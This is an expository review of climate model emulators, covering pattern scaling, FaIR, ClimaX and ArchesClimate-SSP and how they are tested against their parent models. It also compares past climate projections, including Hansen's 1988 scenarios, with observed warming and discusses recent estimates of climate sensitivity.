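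Schmidt also objected that emulators can't be tested on ancient climates such as the last ice age. Subel and Zanna have begun such testing, but their test changed the seasons much more than the average temperature. The ice age would be a far harder test because its air contained about 190 parts per million of carbon dioxide, roughly half the lowest level in ACE2-SOM's training data, and those data include no ice sheets over North America.

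Emulators can help a little in understanding why the climate changes, though his remaining objection was that they don't. Subel and Zanna changed the wind and the heat separately and found that the emulator's total response was close to the sum of its responses to each. A fast emulator makes it practical to run many such experiments. But ACE2-SOM's ocean warmed at the right rate because its errors cancelled, so an explanation based on that simulation would have been wrong, and only the comparison with SHiELD revealed the errors.

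Whether Schmidt's conclusion is right depends partly on what counts as a climate model. ClimateBench v2 includes any program that turns a scenario into climate statistics, and ACE2-SOM comes close to meeting that definition for scenarios in which only carbon dioxide changes, and only slowly. Schmidt expects a climate model to respond to many forcings, including ones outside its training data, and to do so for the right reasons, which none of these emulators has yet done.

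## Emulators tested on new emissions scenarios

ACE2-SOM and similar emulators simulate the weather a few hours at a time. Scenario emulators instead compute the temperature and rainfall of each future year directly from emissions, or from the forcing that emissions cause. Modellers fit a scenario emulator to stored simulations from a physics-based model, called its "parent", and then use it to estimate what the parent would have produced for emissions scenarios it was never run on.

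### Pattern scaling

The simplest scenario emulator is pattern scaling, which dates from 1990. It needs one multiplication for each place:

local change = local coefficient × global warming

To find the coefficient for a grid cell, a modeller plots the parent model's local temperature change against its global warming and fits a straight line, whose slope is the coefficient. If the coefficient is 1.6 and the globe warms by 2°C, the local warming is 1.6 × 2 = 3.2°C. The same coefficient applies to every year and scenario.

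Giani, Fiore and colleagues (2024), in *Origin and Limits of Invariant Warming Patterns in Climate Models*, compared the average warming of CMIP6 models in the lowest and highest emissions scenarios. After they divided local warming by global warming, the two maps were nearly the same outside the Arctic and a few other regions. They explain this by applying the energy-balance equation, C dT/dt = F − λT, to each region separately, with its own C and λ. If the forcing grows exponentially, as F₀e^(t/τ), the warming in each region is

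T = F / (λ + C/τ)

Dividing one region's warming by another's cancels F, so the ratio is constant. This is a good approximation in most scenarios because forcing grows smoothly enough.

Pattern scaling becomes inaccurate when forcing falls. Giani and colleagues simulated an imaginary planet with three equal regions: land, low-latitude ocean and high-latitude ocean. Forcing rose to a peak and then declined, so global warming passed 2°C twice, once while rising and once while falling. The high-latitude ocean, which stores a lot of heat, had warmed by 0.5°C the first time and 1.5°C the second. Pattern scaling gave 0.8°C for that region both times. No heat moves between regions on this planet, so the numbers are only illustrative, but forcing also peaks and declines in the lowest CMIP7 scenarios.

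Reflective particles cause a different problem, because they cool some regions much more than others. If two scenarios both reach 2°C of global warming, but India has clean air in one and thick haze in the other, pattern scaling will predict the same temperature for India in both. In the Arctic, melting ice can make warming accelerate. Giani and colleagues built a simple example of this in which a straight-line prediction of Arctic temperature was eventually off by more than 5°C.

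Pattern scaling predicts rainfall less well than temperature, since rainfall doesn't always change in proportion to global warming. *Score-based generative emulation of impact-relevant Earth system model outputs* (2025) points out that pattern scaling also leaves out internal variability. The method gives the expected warming in a place but not the heat of an unusually hot year. The paper's emulator feeds the scaled pattern into a generative network, which adds the variability.

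### FaIR and the IPCC

Pattern scaling needs a figure for global warming, which often comes from a simple climate model. One of the best known is FaIR, short for Finite Amplitude Impulse Response. It turns emissions into concentrations in the air, concentrations into forcing, and forcing into a global temperature. The version in the IPCC's sixth assessment used two layers for the last stage:

C dT/dt = F − λT − εγ(T − T₀)

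C₀ dT₀/dt = γ(T − T₀)

T is the warming of the surface and T₀ the warming of the deep ocean. The constant γ sets how fast heat passes between them, and ε allows the planet's heat loss to change while the deep ocean is still warming. FaIR has no spatial grid and does not simulate clouds or weather.

The IPCC relied on FaIR partly because the CMIP6 models, on average, simulated more warming in recent decades than was observed. Modellers produced many versions of FaIR with different constants and kept those that matched measurements of warming, ocean heat uptake and carbon dioxide concentrations. The IPCC used these versions to project global warming, attribute past warming to particular gases and estimate how much more carbon people can emit without exceeding a temperature limit.

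In *Evaluating Physical Climate Model Emulators for Global Warming Projections* (2025), Nayak, Armour and Battisti tested this procedure with a perfect-model test, which treated each of four CMIP6 models in turn as the real world. For each model, they generated thousands of versions of the two-layer equations, kept those that matched its surface warming and ocean heat uptake in 2000–2020, and ran them to 2100 under a middle emissions scenario. Their average warming was close to the CMIP6 model's in three cases and about 0.4°C too low in the fourth, IPSL-CM6A-LR. Individual versions differed considerably.

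Some of the matches were good only because errors in λ and in ocean heat uptake cancelled each other. The test was also easier than the IPCC's task, because Nayak and colleagues took the forcing from each CMIP6 model, whereas nobody knows the real forcing that precisely. Still, the result is fairly reassuring about global temperature in a middle scenario. Calibrating the equations to a sudden quadrupling of carbon dioxide, a common alternative, produced too much warming in three of the four cases.

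FaIR and pattern scaling together can turn emissions into a map of warming with very little computing, but they handle particles badly. *FaIRGP* (2023) added a statistical correction to this combination and reproduced a parent climate model's regional response to past particle emissions more accurately, although the corrected map still looked too much like the original fixed pattern.

### Deep learning against a straight line

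A neural network could in principle learn what a straight-line fit can't, such as the local effect of particles. In 2022, Watson-Parris and colleagues published the first version of ClimateBench, a standard competition for emulators. Emulators use total carbon dioxide emissions to date, yearly methane emissions, and maps of sulphur dioxide and soot emissions to predict yearly maps from one climate model, NorESM2-LM, averaged over three runs of each scenario. They train on 753 simulated years from the past and from three future scenarios, SSP1-2.6, SSP3-7.0 and SSP5-8.5. The test is to predict 2080–2100 in SSP2-4.5, which isn't in the training data.

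Deep-learning emulators appeared to lead this competition until Lütjens, Ferrari and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of internal variability on benchmarking deep learning climate emulators*, entered pattern scaling on equal terms. An earlier entry had used the parent's own global temperature as an input. Lütjens and colleagues estimated it with a straight line from total carbon dioxide emissions. These are the normalised errors in the predicted maps, where lower is better:

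| | Pattern scaling | ClimaX | CNN-LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.079 | 0.085 | 0.107 |
| Difference between day and night temperatures | 8.02 | 6.69 | 9.92 |
| Rainfall | 1.87 | 2.19 | 2.13 |
| Heavy rainfall | 2.25 | 2.68 | 2.61 |

The neural network ClimaX has 108 million parameters, while pattern scaling has about 28,000. In one part of the comparison, ClimaX won only on the temperature difference between day and night, which airborne particles strongly affect. It did better in other parts, including global average rainfall, and the two methods tied overall across the 12 scores.

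The rainfall result was suspicious because a straight-line fit should do worst on rainfall. Lütjens and colleagues suspected that internal variability was the cause. Averaging three runs still leaves 58% of the random variation in a single run, and a flexible network can fit a wet decade as if emissions had caused it, while a straight line is too rigid to do so.

They tested this with another parent model, MPI-ESM1.2-LR, which has 50 runs of each scenario. They trained pattern scaling and a CNN-LSTM on averages of between one and 50 runs, and always scored them against the average of all 50. Pattern scaling usually predicted rainfall better when trained on three runs. The two did about equally well with six, and the network did better with more. But the network also did better with some sets of three runs, so the ranking in the original competition may have depended on which three runs NorESM's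 modellers happened to make.

With all 50 runs, the network's rainfall error was 0.075 mm a day and pattern scaling's was 0.079, a difference that would hardly matter to anyone using the maps. For temperature, pattern scaling was more accurate however many runs were available, with an error of 0.10°C against the network's 0.14°C when all 50 were used. The network even had a small unfair advantage, because Lütjens and colleagues stopped its training when its error on the test scenario stopped improving. Anyone proposing a more elaborate emulator of yearly temperature should therefore have to show that it is more accurate than linear pattern scaling.

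### Withholding the future

The ClimateBench test scenario, SSP2-4.5, lies between scenarios in the training data, so an emulator can do well by interpolating. In *Do Machine Learning Climate Models Work in Changing Climate Dynamics?*, Navarro, Li and colleagues (2025) tested emulators on other scenarios, holding out one at a time and training on the rest. For SSP3-7.0, which also lies between two others, most errors fell or changed little. For SSP1-2.6, at the low end, ClimaX's errors were 29% to 137% higher than on SSP2-4.5, depending on the parent climate model. For SSP5-8.5, at the high end, the errors of a simpler network, U-Net, were 27% to 69% higher. The errors of a third network, ConvLSTM, changed by less than 5% on both scenarios. These results suggest that the position of the test scenario matters a great deal, although some scenarios may be harder to predict regardless of position.

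When one scenario is left out of training, the others still contain a warmer world simulated by the same parent model. Machine-learning researchers call this overlap leakage or contamination. Navarro, Wolf and colleagues (*Assessing the Robustness of Climate Foundation Models under No-Analog Distribution Shifts*, March 2026) removed every future scenario and trained U-Net, ConvLSTM and ClimaX only on 1850–2014. They then tested the models on SSP1-2.6 and SSP5-8.5. Rainfall errors were 2% to 8% higher than on withheld data from the past. Temperature errors were 4% to 8% higher for ClimaX but 2% to 5% lower for the two simpler networks.

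These small changes are weak evidence that the networks can handle new scenarios, because their errors were large even for the past, between 0.8 and 1.1 on a scale where good emulators score 0.2 to 0.3. A network that has learned little about the effect of emissions has little skill to lose in a new scenario. Some leakage also remained, because ClimaX had been pretrained on historical simulations from many CMIP6 models. The experiment is a sound way to withhold the future, but it needs repeating with emulators that work well on the past.

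In *No Epoch Like the Present* (May 2026), Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues argued that this problem is unavoidable, because predicting a changing climate always means predicting conditions outside the training data. They found that the global distribution of temperature, moisture, rainfall and air pressure patterns in ERA5 has moved steadily away from that of 1979–1988. They suggested using the seasons as an easy test, and trained up to 200 small networks to predict monthly rainfall in the cool season, then tested them in the warm one. In three of four regions, the networks that handled the change of season best also performed best when trained on 1979–1988 and tested on 2019–2025.

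Their main tests concern hybrid models, not scenario emulators, and a seasonal test wouldn't work for an emulator whose inputs are yearly emissions. But the argument applies at least as strongly to scenario emulators because, while summer returns every year, cumulative carbon dioxide emissions reach a new high every year until people remove more than they emit.

### Gases that rise together

*Emulating the Forced Response of Climate Models with Generative Machine Learning* (Clyne, Kaltenborn and colleagues, 2026) tested a more ambitious emulator, ArchesClimate-SSP. It steps through monthly averages of the atmosphere and upper ocean instead of going straight from forcing to climate. Its inputs include concentrations of carbon dioxide, methane and nitrous oxide, as well as ozone and several kinds of particles. Like AIFS-SUBS, it uses random noise to generate an ensemble.

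The emulator's strictest test was SSP5-3.4, a scenario in which carbon dioxide peaks in mid-century and then declines. Clyne and colleagues hadn't used this scenario for training or choosing the design. The emulator's error in land temperature for the 2090s was 0.97°C, against 1.10°C for MESMER-M, an established statistical emulator that was given the parent's yearly temperatures. This is a good result for falling concentrations, but it doesn't show that the emulator is clearly better than MESMER-M. When Clyne and colleagues trained three copies that differed only in their random starting point, the errors on another scenario ranged from 1.04 to 1.26°C. The parent had also run SSP5-3.4 only once, so part of each error is weather that no emulator could predict.

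The emulator also followed the parent model's global warming in SSP5-8.5, even after 2081, when carbon dioxide rose above any level in the training data. It was least accurate in the Arctic.

Clyne and colleagues then held one gas at a time at its pre-industrial level. Without the rise in nitrous oxide, the emulator predicted a world 2.0°C cooler by 2100, about ten times the expected 0.2°C. Without the rise in carbon dioxide, it also predicted 2.0°C of cooling, compared with an expected 1.5°C. The two gases rise together in most of the training scenarios, so the emulator couldn't separate their effects, just as ACE2 couldn't separate those of carbon dioxide and sea temperature. A government that used this emulator to judge a plan for reducing nitrous oxide from fertiliser would greatly overestimate the benefit, even though the emulator scored well on complete scenarios.

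The emulator also failed to reproduce its parent model's response to a sudden quadrupling of carbon dioxide. The parent warmed gradually as its ocean took up heat, but the emulator came within 1°C of its final temperature in the first five years. ACE2-SOM's atmosphere failed in much the same way. A version of the new emulator trained to make a single prediction, without random variations, warmed gradually, but not enough.

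### Designing the training scenarios

One remedy for linked inputs, as with Ai2's random-CO2 simulations, is to train on unrealistic scenarios. Womack, Bouabid and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal scenario design for climate emulation*, let an algorithm find them. If U is a path of emissions, θ(U) is the emulator that results from training on it, and E is that emulator's error on a set of test scenarios, the task is to

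choose U to minimise E(θ(U))

The algorithm starts with an arbitrary emissions path, such as a constant one. A simple climate model similar to FaIR computes the resulting temperatures, and a small neural network trains on them. The algorithm then calculates how a slight change in each year's emissions would have altered the network's final error, adjusts the path and starts again. Repeating this hundreds of times would take far too much computation with a full climate model, but it is feasible with a simple one.

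The resulting paths are unlike any a society would choose. In one, carbon dioxide emissions swing between minus 46 billion and 146 billion tonnes a year. Rapid and slow swings help show how the climate responds on different timescales. In the paths with several pollutants, greenhouse gases vary faster than particles, which should make the effects of the two easier to separate.

With five pollutants, an emulator trained on one such path had a median error 53% lower than one trained on six standard CMIP7 scenarios. That figure overstates the method's advantage, because the algorithm had designed the path to do well on the same test scenarios. Womack and colleagues therefore also withheld several groups of scenarios from the algorithm, and the emulator still predicted most of them accurately. It was less accurate when carbon dioxide emissions stopped, but still much more accurate than the emulator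 trained on standard scenarios. To separate the pollutants' effects this well, the algorithm needed a wide variety of test scenarios, including some in which only one pollutant changed.

The best evidence comes from a different parent model, the MIT Earth System Model, which simulates average temperatures for bands of latitude. Womack and colleagues ran two of the designed paths through it, with carbon dioxide as the only pollutant, and trained an emulator on the output. On a separate group of CMIP7 scenarios, its error was 33% lower than that of an emulator trained on the six standard scenarios. Training on just one designed path lowered the error by 27%. The designed paths were therefore useful beyond the simple model, even though its temperatures differed from the MIT model's by as much as 2.5°C in some high-warming scenarios.

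The November announcement, WebWire's *New research could lead to faster, trustworthy AI models for climate prediction*, goes somewhat further than the paper. It says users would need to run a full climate model only once, but Womack and colleagues haven't yet tried the method on one. The announcement also says the emulator can capture the effects of local pollution controls, though the paper's test of this used global averages and left out regional differences.

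### What an emulator inherits

All these scores measure how closely an emulator matches its parent model. Suppose the parent predicts 3.0°C of warming in some scenario, but the Earth would actually warm by 2.4°C. An emulator that matches the parent to within 0.1°C will predict between 2.9 and 3.1°C, which is 0.5 to 0.7°C too high. Better training would only bring its prediction closer to 3.0°C.

Clyne and colleagues also trained the same design on CanESM5, and it reproduced that model's warming reasonably well too. CanESM5 is one of the models that have warmed too fast since 2015, so a good emulator of it will also warm too fast. *Building Interpretable Climate Emulators for Economics* (2024) makes the same point about pattern scaling, whose coefficients vary with the climate model used to fit them. Economists who use one set of coefficients to estimate the damage from warming are relying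 on one model's projection of where the warming will occur.

FaIR is a partial exception because modellers can calibrate it directly to observations. Multiplying its global temperature by a spatial pattern from a CMIP model can correct for that model warming too much overall, but any error in the pattern remains.

Within these limits, cheap emulators are very useful. Lütjens and colleagues estimate that five runs of one scenario with a typical CMIP6 model would cost about $325,000 in rented computing. CMIP7 has only seven main scenarios, which may not cover a government's question, such as what happens if it delays a methane policy by ten years. Pattern scaling can give a reasonable answer for temperature almost immediately, if particle emissions don't change much.

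Emulators are also good for producing large ensembles. ArchesClimate-SSP simulates 85 years in about a minute and a half on one graphics processor, so a thousand such simulations would take about a day. In one withheld scenario, the spread of its ensembles was within about 8% of the spread expected from its errors. Researchers can therefore use it to estimate how often the parent model would produce a rare hot year, which they couldn't do with only a handful of runs.

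Calibration may be the most valuable use of an emulator, because it adds evidence from outside the model being emulated. The IPCC's modellers could try thousands of combinations of constants in FaIR and discard those whose results didn't match the thermometer record. They couldn't have done this with a full climate model, which can take weeks to simulate a single scenario.

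## Past projections compared with the warming that followed

The most direct test of long-range prediction is to compare a projection from decades ago with the temperatures recorded afterwards. If modellers calibrated an emulator to past temperatures, its match to them isn't a prediction. Only physics-based models have projections old enough for this comparison. The learned climate models are a few years old, so nobody will be able to test them this way for another decade or two.

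### Seventeen projections

Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, searched for early papers that gave both projected temperatures and the carbon dioxide levels used to calculate them. They found 14 projections in 11 papers from 1970 to 1993, and added the main projections from the IPCC's first three reports. They compared each projection with five temperature records, from its publication until 2017 or until the projection ended, so the modellers couldn't have tuned their models to those temperatures.

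A projection counted as consistent with observations if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the projected and observed trends included zero. Ten of the 17 projections were consistent. Four of the others projected too much warming and three projected too little. The average skill was 0.69, measured against a prediction of no warming. That baseline was reasonable in the early 1970s, when scientists thought the world had been cooling for decades. By the 1990s, an extension of the recent trend would have been a harder baseline to beat, but Hausfather and colleagues didn't use it.

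The result is also weaker evidence about detailed climate models than it first appears, because most of the 1970s projections came from energy-balance models, and the IPCC's first three reports used simple models fitted to complex ones. The test mostly confirms that scientists had roughly the right figures for the planet's energy budget.

### Allowing for the wrong emissions

If people emit less methane than the modeller assumed, the projected temperature will be too high even if the model is perfect. Only about nine of the 17 projections assumed a forcing within the range of later estimates. Hausfather and colleagues therefore also compared the warming per unit of forcing, which they express as an implied transient response:

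implied response = 3.7 × (change in temperature / change in forcing)

The 3.7 is their value for the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide, in watts per square metre. Suppose a model projected 0.8°C of warming from an extra 1.6 watts per square metre, but the forcing rose by only 1.2 and the planet warmed by 0.6°C. The projection was 0.2°C too high, but the implied warming from doubled carbon dioxide is 1.85°C in both cases, so the model responded correctly to the forcing it was given.

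By this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations. These are the skill scores for some of them:

| Projection | Period | Skill for temperature | Skill for warming per unit of forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitchell, 1970 | 1970–2000 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| Rasool and Schneider, 1971 | 1971–2000 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Sawyer, 1972 | 1972–2000 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Hansen and colleagues, 1988, Scenario A | 1988–2017 | 0.38 | 0.81 |
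| Hansen and colleagues, 1988, Scenario B | 1988–2017 | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Hansen and colleagues, 1988, Scenario C | 1988–2017 | 0.66 | 0.28 |
| IPCC first report | 1990–2017 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Manabe and Stouffer, 1993 | 1993–2017 | 0.71 | 0.87 |

The best-known case is Scenario B, which the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to the US Congress in 1988 and described as perhaps the most plausible of his three. It overestimated the warming to 2017 by about 54%, partly because its forcing rose 27% faster than the real forcing. This was mainly because Hansen's group expected more methane and halocarbons, a family of industrial gases. Adjusted for the difference in forcing, the model warmed about a fifth too much (1.54 / 1.27 = 1.21), which is within the uncertainty.

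Correcting for forcing makes for a fair test of a model's physics, because climate modellers can't be expected to forecast economies and treaties. The correction can also make a projection look worse. Mitchell's projection and several others from the 1970s ignored the time the ocean takes to warm, so they projected too much warming for each unit of forcing. They also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, so their forcing was too low. These two errors largely cancelled, so the projected temperatures were close to those observed.

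But the correction doesn't help anyone who relied on the projected temperature. A planner who trusted Scenario B in 1988 would have prepared for 50% more warming than occurred by 2017. The correction also depends on the real forcing, which nobody measures directly. Hausfather and colleagues used 1,000 different estimates of it, and this uncertainty makes the test easier to pass. The skill of the IPCC's 2001 projection, for example, could be anywhere from −0.13 to 0.98.

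The method can also fail when the forcing follows a very different path from the real one. In Scenario C, forcing hardly changed after 2000, but the simulated planet kept warming because its ocean was still responding to earlier forcing, so the warming per unit of forcing looked too high. The same model passed with Scenarios A and B.

### The comparison up to 2025

Hansen's projection looks more accurate with more years of data. According to RealClimate's *Model-Observation Comparisons*, a page that climate scientists update every year, the world warmed by 0.23°C per decade from 1984 to 2025, compared with 0.29°C in Scenario B. The projected rate is now about a quarter too high, although part of the improvement comes from the earlier starting year.

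Zeke Hausfather compared newer models with temperatures up to late 2025 in Skeptical Science's *Comparing climate models with observations*:

| Models | When modellers ran them | Average warming rate since 1970 | Observed warming in recent years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMIP3 | About 2004 | Almost exactly right | Above nearly all the simulations for trends that start after about 2003 |
| CMIP5 | About 2011 | About 10% too fast | Above nearly all the simulations over the past 18 years |
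| CMIP6 | About 2020 | About 25% too fast | Slightly above the average |
| CMIP6 without the most and least responsive models | About 2020 | About right | Within the range |

Modelled warming since 1970 matches observed warming, but much of that match is not a prediction because modellers already knew the temperatures up to the time they ran the models. The longest real test is of the CMIP3 projections. It covers about 20 years, during which the planet has warmed faster than projected.

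The exceptional warmth since 2023 contributes to this. The global temperature reached about 1.5°C above its pre-industrial level in 2024, which Climate Change Tracker's *Progress of Global Climate Change 2025* attributes to El Niño and unusually warm water in the North Atlantic. In 2025 it fell to 1.39°C above that level, almost the same as the estimated human-caused warming of 1.38°C. The 15-year trend of about 0.4°C per decade is probably inflated because it starts near the strong La Niña of 2011, the cool counterpart of El Niño, and ends near an El Niño. Hausfather puts the current human-caused rate closer to 0.3°C per decade, up from about 0.2°C for most of the period since 1970.

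He also recalls the apparent slowdown in warming between 1998 and 2012, when observations fell below the CMIP5 average. Some of that gap came from a switch from ship to buoy measurements, and much of the rest was internal variability that later reversed. The recent gap is larger and in the opposite direction, but it could shrink in the same way. According to an article on RealClimate (2026), an analysis using three statistical methods detected an acceleration in warming with all of them, and the evidence is robust if the analysis's assumptions hold. The cause could be less cooling from particles, which would be a change in forcing, or stronger feedbacks, which would be much worse.

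### Regional trends

Forty-five years of satellite data let scientists check projections of much more than global temperature. Simpson, Shaw and colleagues (2025) reviewed these comparisons in *Confronting Earth System Model trends with observations*. Climate models correctly predicted that the Arctic would warm fastest, that land would warm more than the sea and that the air would become moister. They also reproduced some changes in winds, including the southern jet stream's shift towards the pole as the ozone layer thinned and the pause in that shift when ozone began to recover.

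The most serious disagreement is in the tropical Pacific. Most models simulate more warming in the east than in the west, but the eastern equatorial Pacific has cooled relative to the west, which has increased the temperature contrast across the ocean. Simpson and colleagues examined 495 simulations of 1979 to 2023, and only one had a trend in this contrast as strong as the average estimate from one set of observations. The learned models in AIMIP could not have this error because they received observed sea temperatures as input.

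Other disagreements include:

- The surface of the Southern Ocean has cooled slightly since 1979, and its sea ice expanded until a sudden decline in recent years. Models usually simulate warming and a loss of ice.
- The winter jet stream over the North Atlantic strengthened between 1951 and 2020, which affected rainfall in Europe. Blackport and Fyfe, in *Climate models fail to capture strengthening wintertime North Atlantic jet*, found a larger increase in the observations than in any of 303 simulations from 44 models.
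- Heatwaves in western Europe have intensified 3.5 to 4 times as fast as the global average temperature, according to Shaw (2026), and models don't reproduce this.
- The amount of vapour in the air near the ground should have risen in dry regions by almost 7% per degree of warming, but on average it hasn't risen at all.
- The contrast in rainfall between wet and dry parts of the tropics has grown more than in most simulations.

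*Regional Climate Change* (2024) adds monsoon rainfall to the list of mismatches. It notes that internal variability and differences between models aren't enough to explain the mismatches in monsoons and tropical sea temperatures.

### Model error, wrong forcing or chance

Even if a model is sound, its results can differ from observations because of errors in its inputs or in the observations themselves. For example, CMIP6 models reproduce the weakening of northern summer storms, which CMIP5 models missed. This may be because CMIP6 used better estimates of particle pollution, although researchers have demonstrated this rigorously in only one model. In the observations, an apparent increase in extreme winter cold in the northern hemisphere disappeared once researchers allowed for changes in where measurements came from.

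Chance is harder to rule out, partly because researchers look at so many trends. If they tested 100 independent trends in a perfect model at the 5% level, about five would appear wrong. Simpson and colleagues add that a mismatch is probably easier to publish than a success. One simulation in 495 still seems too few for chance to explain the Pacific trend comfortably. But 20 of the 495 (about 4%) exceeded the lowest estimate of the observed trend, so the strength of the case against chance depends on how accurate the sea temperature data are.

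The cause of the eastern Pacific's relative cooling matters for the whole planet, because warming there tends to amplify global warming, as an El Niño does. If it was a chance fluctuation, it has temporarily held back global warming, which may catch up when the fluctuation ends. If greenhouse gases caused it, the models simulate the response to those gases incorrectly, and the cooling could persist. There is some evidence of model error, since models with finer grids make better predictions a few years ahead in both the tropical Pacific and the Southern Ocean, and cooling the Southern Ocean in a model also cools the Pacific further north.

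In *The other climate crisis*, Shaw and Stevens (2025) attribute many regional failures to the assumption, common in climate modeling, that large and small scales are clearly separated. The atmosphere has no such separation, though the assumption worked well for predicting global temperature. In its statement *Regional climate signals pose new challenges for climate science*, the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology stresses that the regional failures don't weaken the case for cutting emissions, because the global prediction rests on basic physics.

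Gavin Schmidt, a co-author of the 2020 study of old projections, replied on RealClimate (2025) that it may be premature to talk of a crisis. He points to Arctic sea ice, where an earlier mismatch shrank as modelling centres developed new generations of models. He is right that ordinary development can resolve such problems, but sea ice is an awkward example. Simpson and colleagues cite a study of CMIP5 in which only the simulations with too much global warming lost ice as fast as the real Arctic, so a better match doesn't necessarily mean that the model has improved.

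### Models that warm too fast

CMIP6 overestimated the warming since 1970 because some of its models are unusually sensitive, eventually warming by more than 5°C if carbon dioxide doubles. Changes in how these models simulate clouds are a likely reason. Earlier IPCC reports had used the average and spread of all the models. For its sixth assessment, the IPCC instead combined the simulations with observed warming and separate estimates of climate sensitivity. This lowered its projections to about the level of CMIP5.

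In 2022, Hausfather and colleagues proposed the simpler solution of keeping only the models whose transient response is between 1.4 and 2.2°C, the IPCC's likely range. The average of the remaining models nearly matches the IPCC's projections, and researchers can still use most of the simulations.

Many studies nevertheless weight every model equally, a practice that critics call model democracy. This avoids an arbitrary choice of test, and Watson-Parris and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed way to use present observations to constrain projections. But equal weighting may count one group's mistake several times, because modelling centres share code and often submit several versions of a model. Watson-Parris and colleagues think the evidence against equal weighting is growing, and cite methods that give less weight to inaccurate models and near-duplicates.

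*Estimating Climate Sensitivity Using Bayesian Model Averaging for CMIP Models* (2026) weights models by how well they match observations, which automatically reduces the influence of those that are too warm. Its projections were still higher than those of the unweighted CMIP6 models. Any bias in the observations, such as from gaps in ocean measurements, would also bias the projections.

For global temperature, discarding models that clearly contradict the record seems better than including them in the average, but it is hard to decide what the record rules out.

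### Two explanations for the same warming

Nobody knows exactly how much particles from burning fuels cool the planet. Boardman, Clarke and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivity and recent record-breaking warm years*, quote a range of 0.6 to 1.6 watts per square metre for this cooling. This uncertainty lets models with very different sensitivities match the same past warming, like the two imaginary models described earlier. Jeffrey Kiehl drew attention to this in 2007.

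Suppose greenhouse gases have added 3.6 watts per square metre and the planet has warmed by 1.2°C. If warming is proportional to the net forcing, the two ends of the particle range give very different models:

| | Weak particle cooling | Strong particle cooling |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling from particles (watts per square metre) | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Net forcing (watts per square metre) | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Warming so far | 1.2°C | 1.2°C |
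| Transient response to doubled carbon dioxide | 1.6°C | 2.3°C |
| Warming in the next decade | 0.22°C | 0.48°C |

The last row assumes that greenhouse gases add another 0.4 watts per square metre while cleaner air removes a quarter of the particle cooling. The model with strong cooling then warms faster because its forcing rises more and it responds more to each unit of forcing.

For much of the 20th century, particles and greenhouse gases increased together, so the record couldn't separate these explanations. Global sulphur dioxide emissions, the source of many of the particles, peaked in the 1970s and have fallen since 1980. Recent decades should therefore be more informative than the century before them.

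### What ten more years could reveal

Watson-Parris and colleagues estimated how much temperatures from 2015 to 2025 could narrow the uncertainty in climate sensitivity and the strength of particle cooling. In place of real observations, they used global temperatures from a single detailed model, NorESM2-LM, under a middle emissions scenario. They then used the simple climate model FaIR to calculate which combinations of the two quantities were compatible with that simulated record.

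With data up to 2014, many combinations fitted, and the projected warming by mid-century spanned almost 1°C. Adding data from 2015 to 2025 cut the variance of the projection by 42% to 54%, depending on which of three NorESM2-LM runs supplied the data. It also moved the centre of the projections to NorESM2-LM's actual forced warming. Nearly all the information came from how warm the new decade was compared with earlier ones, and the trend within the decade was mostly noise.

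Halving the variance narrows the range by only about 29%, because variance is the square of the standard deviation. A range of 1°C would shrink to about 0.7°C, which is useful but leaves plenty of uncertainty. The calculation is also idealised, because it assumes that only two quantities are uncertain and that one model's climate can represent the real one, and it covers only the global average. Watson-Parris and colleagues expect regional changes to be harder to constrain, though they note that they didn't use the information in regional and seasonal observations.

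### Two estimates from the real record

Researchers working with real temperatures have reached conflicting conclusions. Boardman and colleagues compared 31 CMIP6 models and found that those with more warming since 1975 also have a larger transient response. They fitted a straight line to this relationship:

transient response = s × past warming + η

Here s is the slope of the line and η is its intercept. Using the observed warming up to 2024, Boardman and colleagues estimated a transient response of 1.81°C, with a 90% range of 1.28 to 2.33°C. This is close to the IPCC's estimate of 1.8°C and its range of 1.2 to 2.4°C. Including 2020 to 2024 raised the estimate only slightly, so they conclude that the record warmth of 2023 and 2024 doesn't justify higher projections.

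Gyuleva, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Recent Temperature and Energy Imbalance Trends Point to Higher Estimates*, used a similar method but first tried to remove internal variability from the observations. They trained a statistical model on climate simulations to recognise temperature patterns that temporarily warm or cool the planet. They estimated that these patterns had slowed warming between 1981 and 2014, the period used in one influential earlier study. Correcting for this raised the estimated transient response by about 0.2°C. With filtered temperatures from 2001 to 2024, their best estimate of the transient response was 2.0°C.

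Gyuleva and colleagues also used satellite measurements of the energy the planet absorbs and emits. In models with a larger transient response, absorbed sunlight increases more as clouds and ice shrink, and heat lost to space increases more because the planet warms faster. The observed trends resemble those in these models, giving an estimate of 2.4°C for the transient response. From temperature and radiation together, Gyuleva and colleagues derived a range of 1.9 to 2.6°C. Aris (2026), in *The world is on track to warm 25% more*, reports a central value of 2.25°C, 25% above the IPCC's. CICERO's *observed trend in earth energy imbalance may provide a constraint* describes an earlier comparison of 37 models with the same kind of data. Models with an equilibrium sensitivity below 2.9°C fitted poorly.

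The satellite evidence deserves attention because the energy imbalance has grown quickly, from an average of 0.79 watts per square metre in 2006–2018 to 1.12 in 2013–2025, according to Carbon Brief's *How a record-high ‘energy imbalance’ is driving global warming*. But an article in Eos lists particles among the possible reasons why models underestimated the increase. Cleaner air lets in more sunlight however sensitive the climate is. If the models have the wrong particle forcing, Gyuleva and colleagues' method could therefore overestimate sensitivity. They found no systematic error in the total forcing since 2014, but they can't exclude regional errors in the particles.

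Another weakness is that no model matched both the observed warming since 1981 and the radiation trends since 2001, even after filtering. When Gyuleva and colleagues used 2001 to 2024 for both, one family of models matched both. A relationship across models is doubtful evidence about the real climate if hardly any of the models match the observations.

Boardman and colleagues' lower estimate has a different problem. They average temperatures over 11 years, which removes most of the effect of individual El Niños but not of a Pacific pattern that lasts for decades. When they allowed for much larger internal variability, their range widened only to 1.18–2.42°C. But this test doesn't move the centre of the range, so it wouldn't correct the estimate if the Pacific had slowed warming throughout the period.
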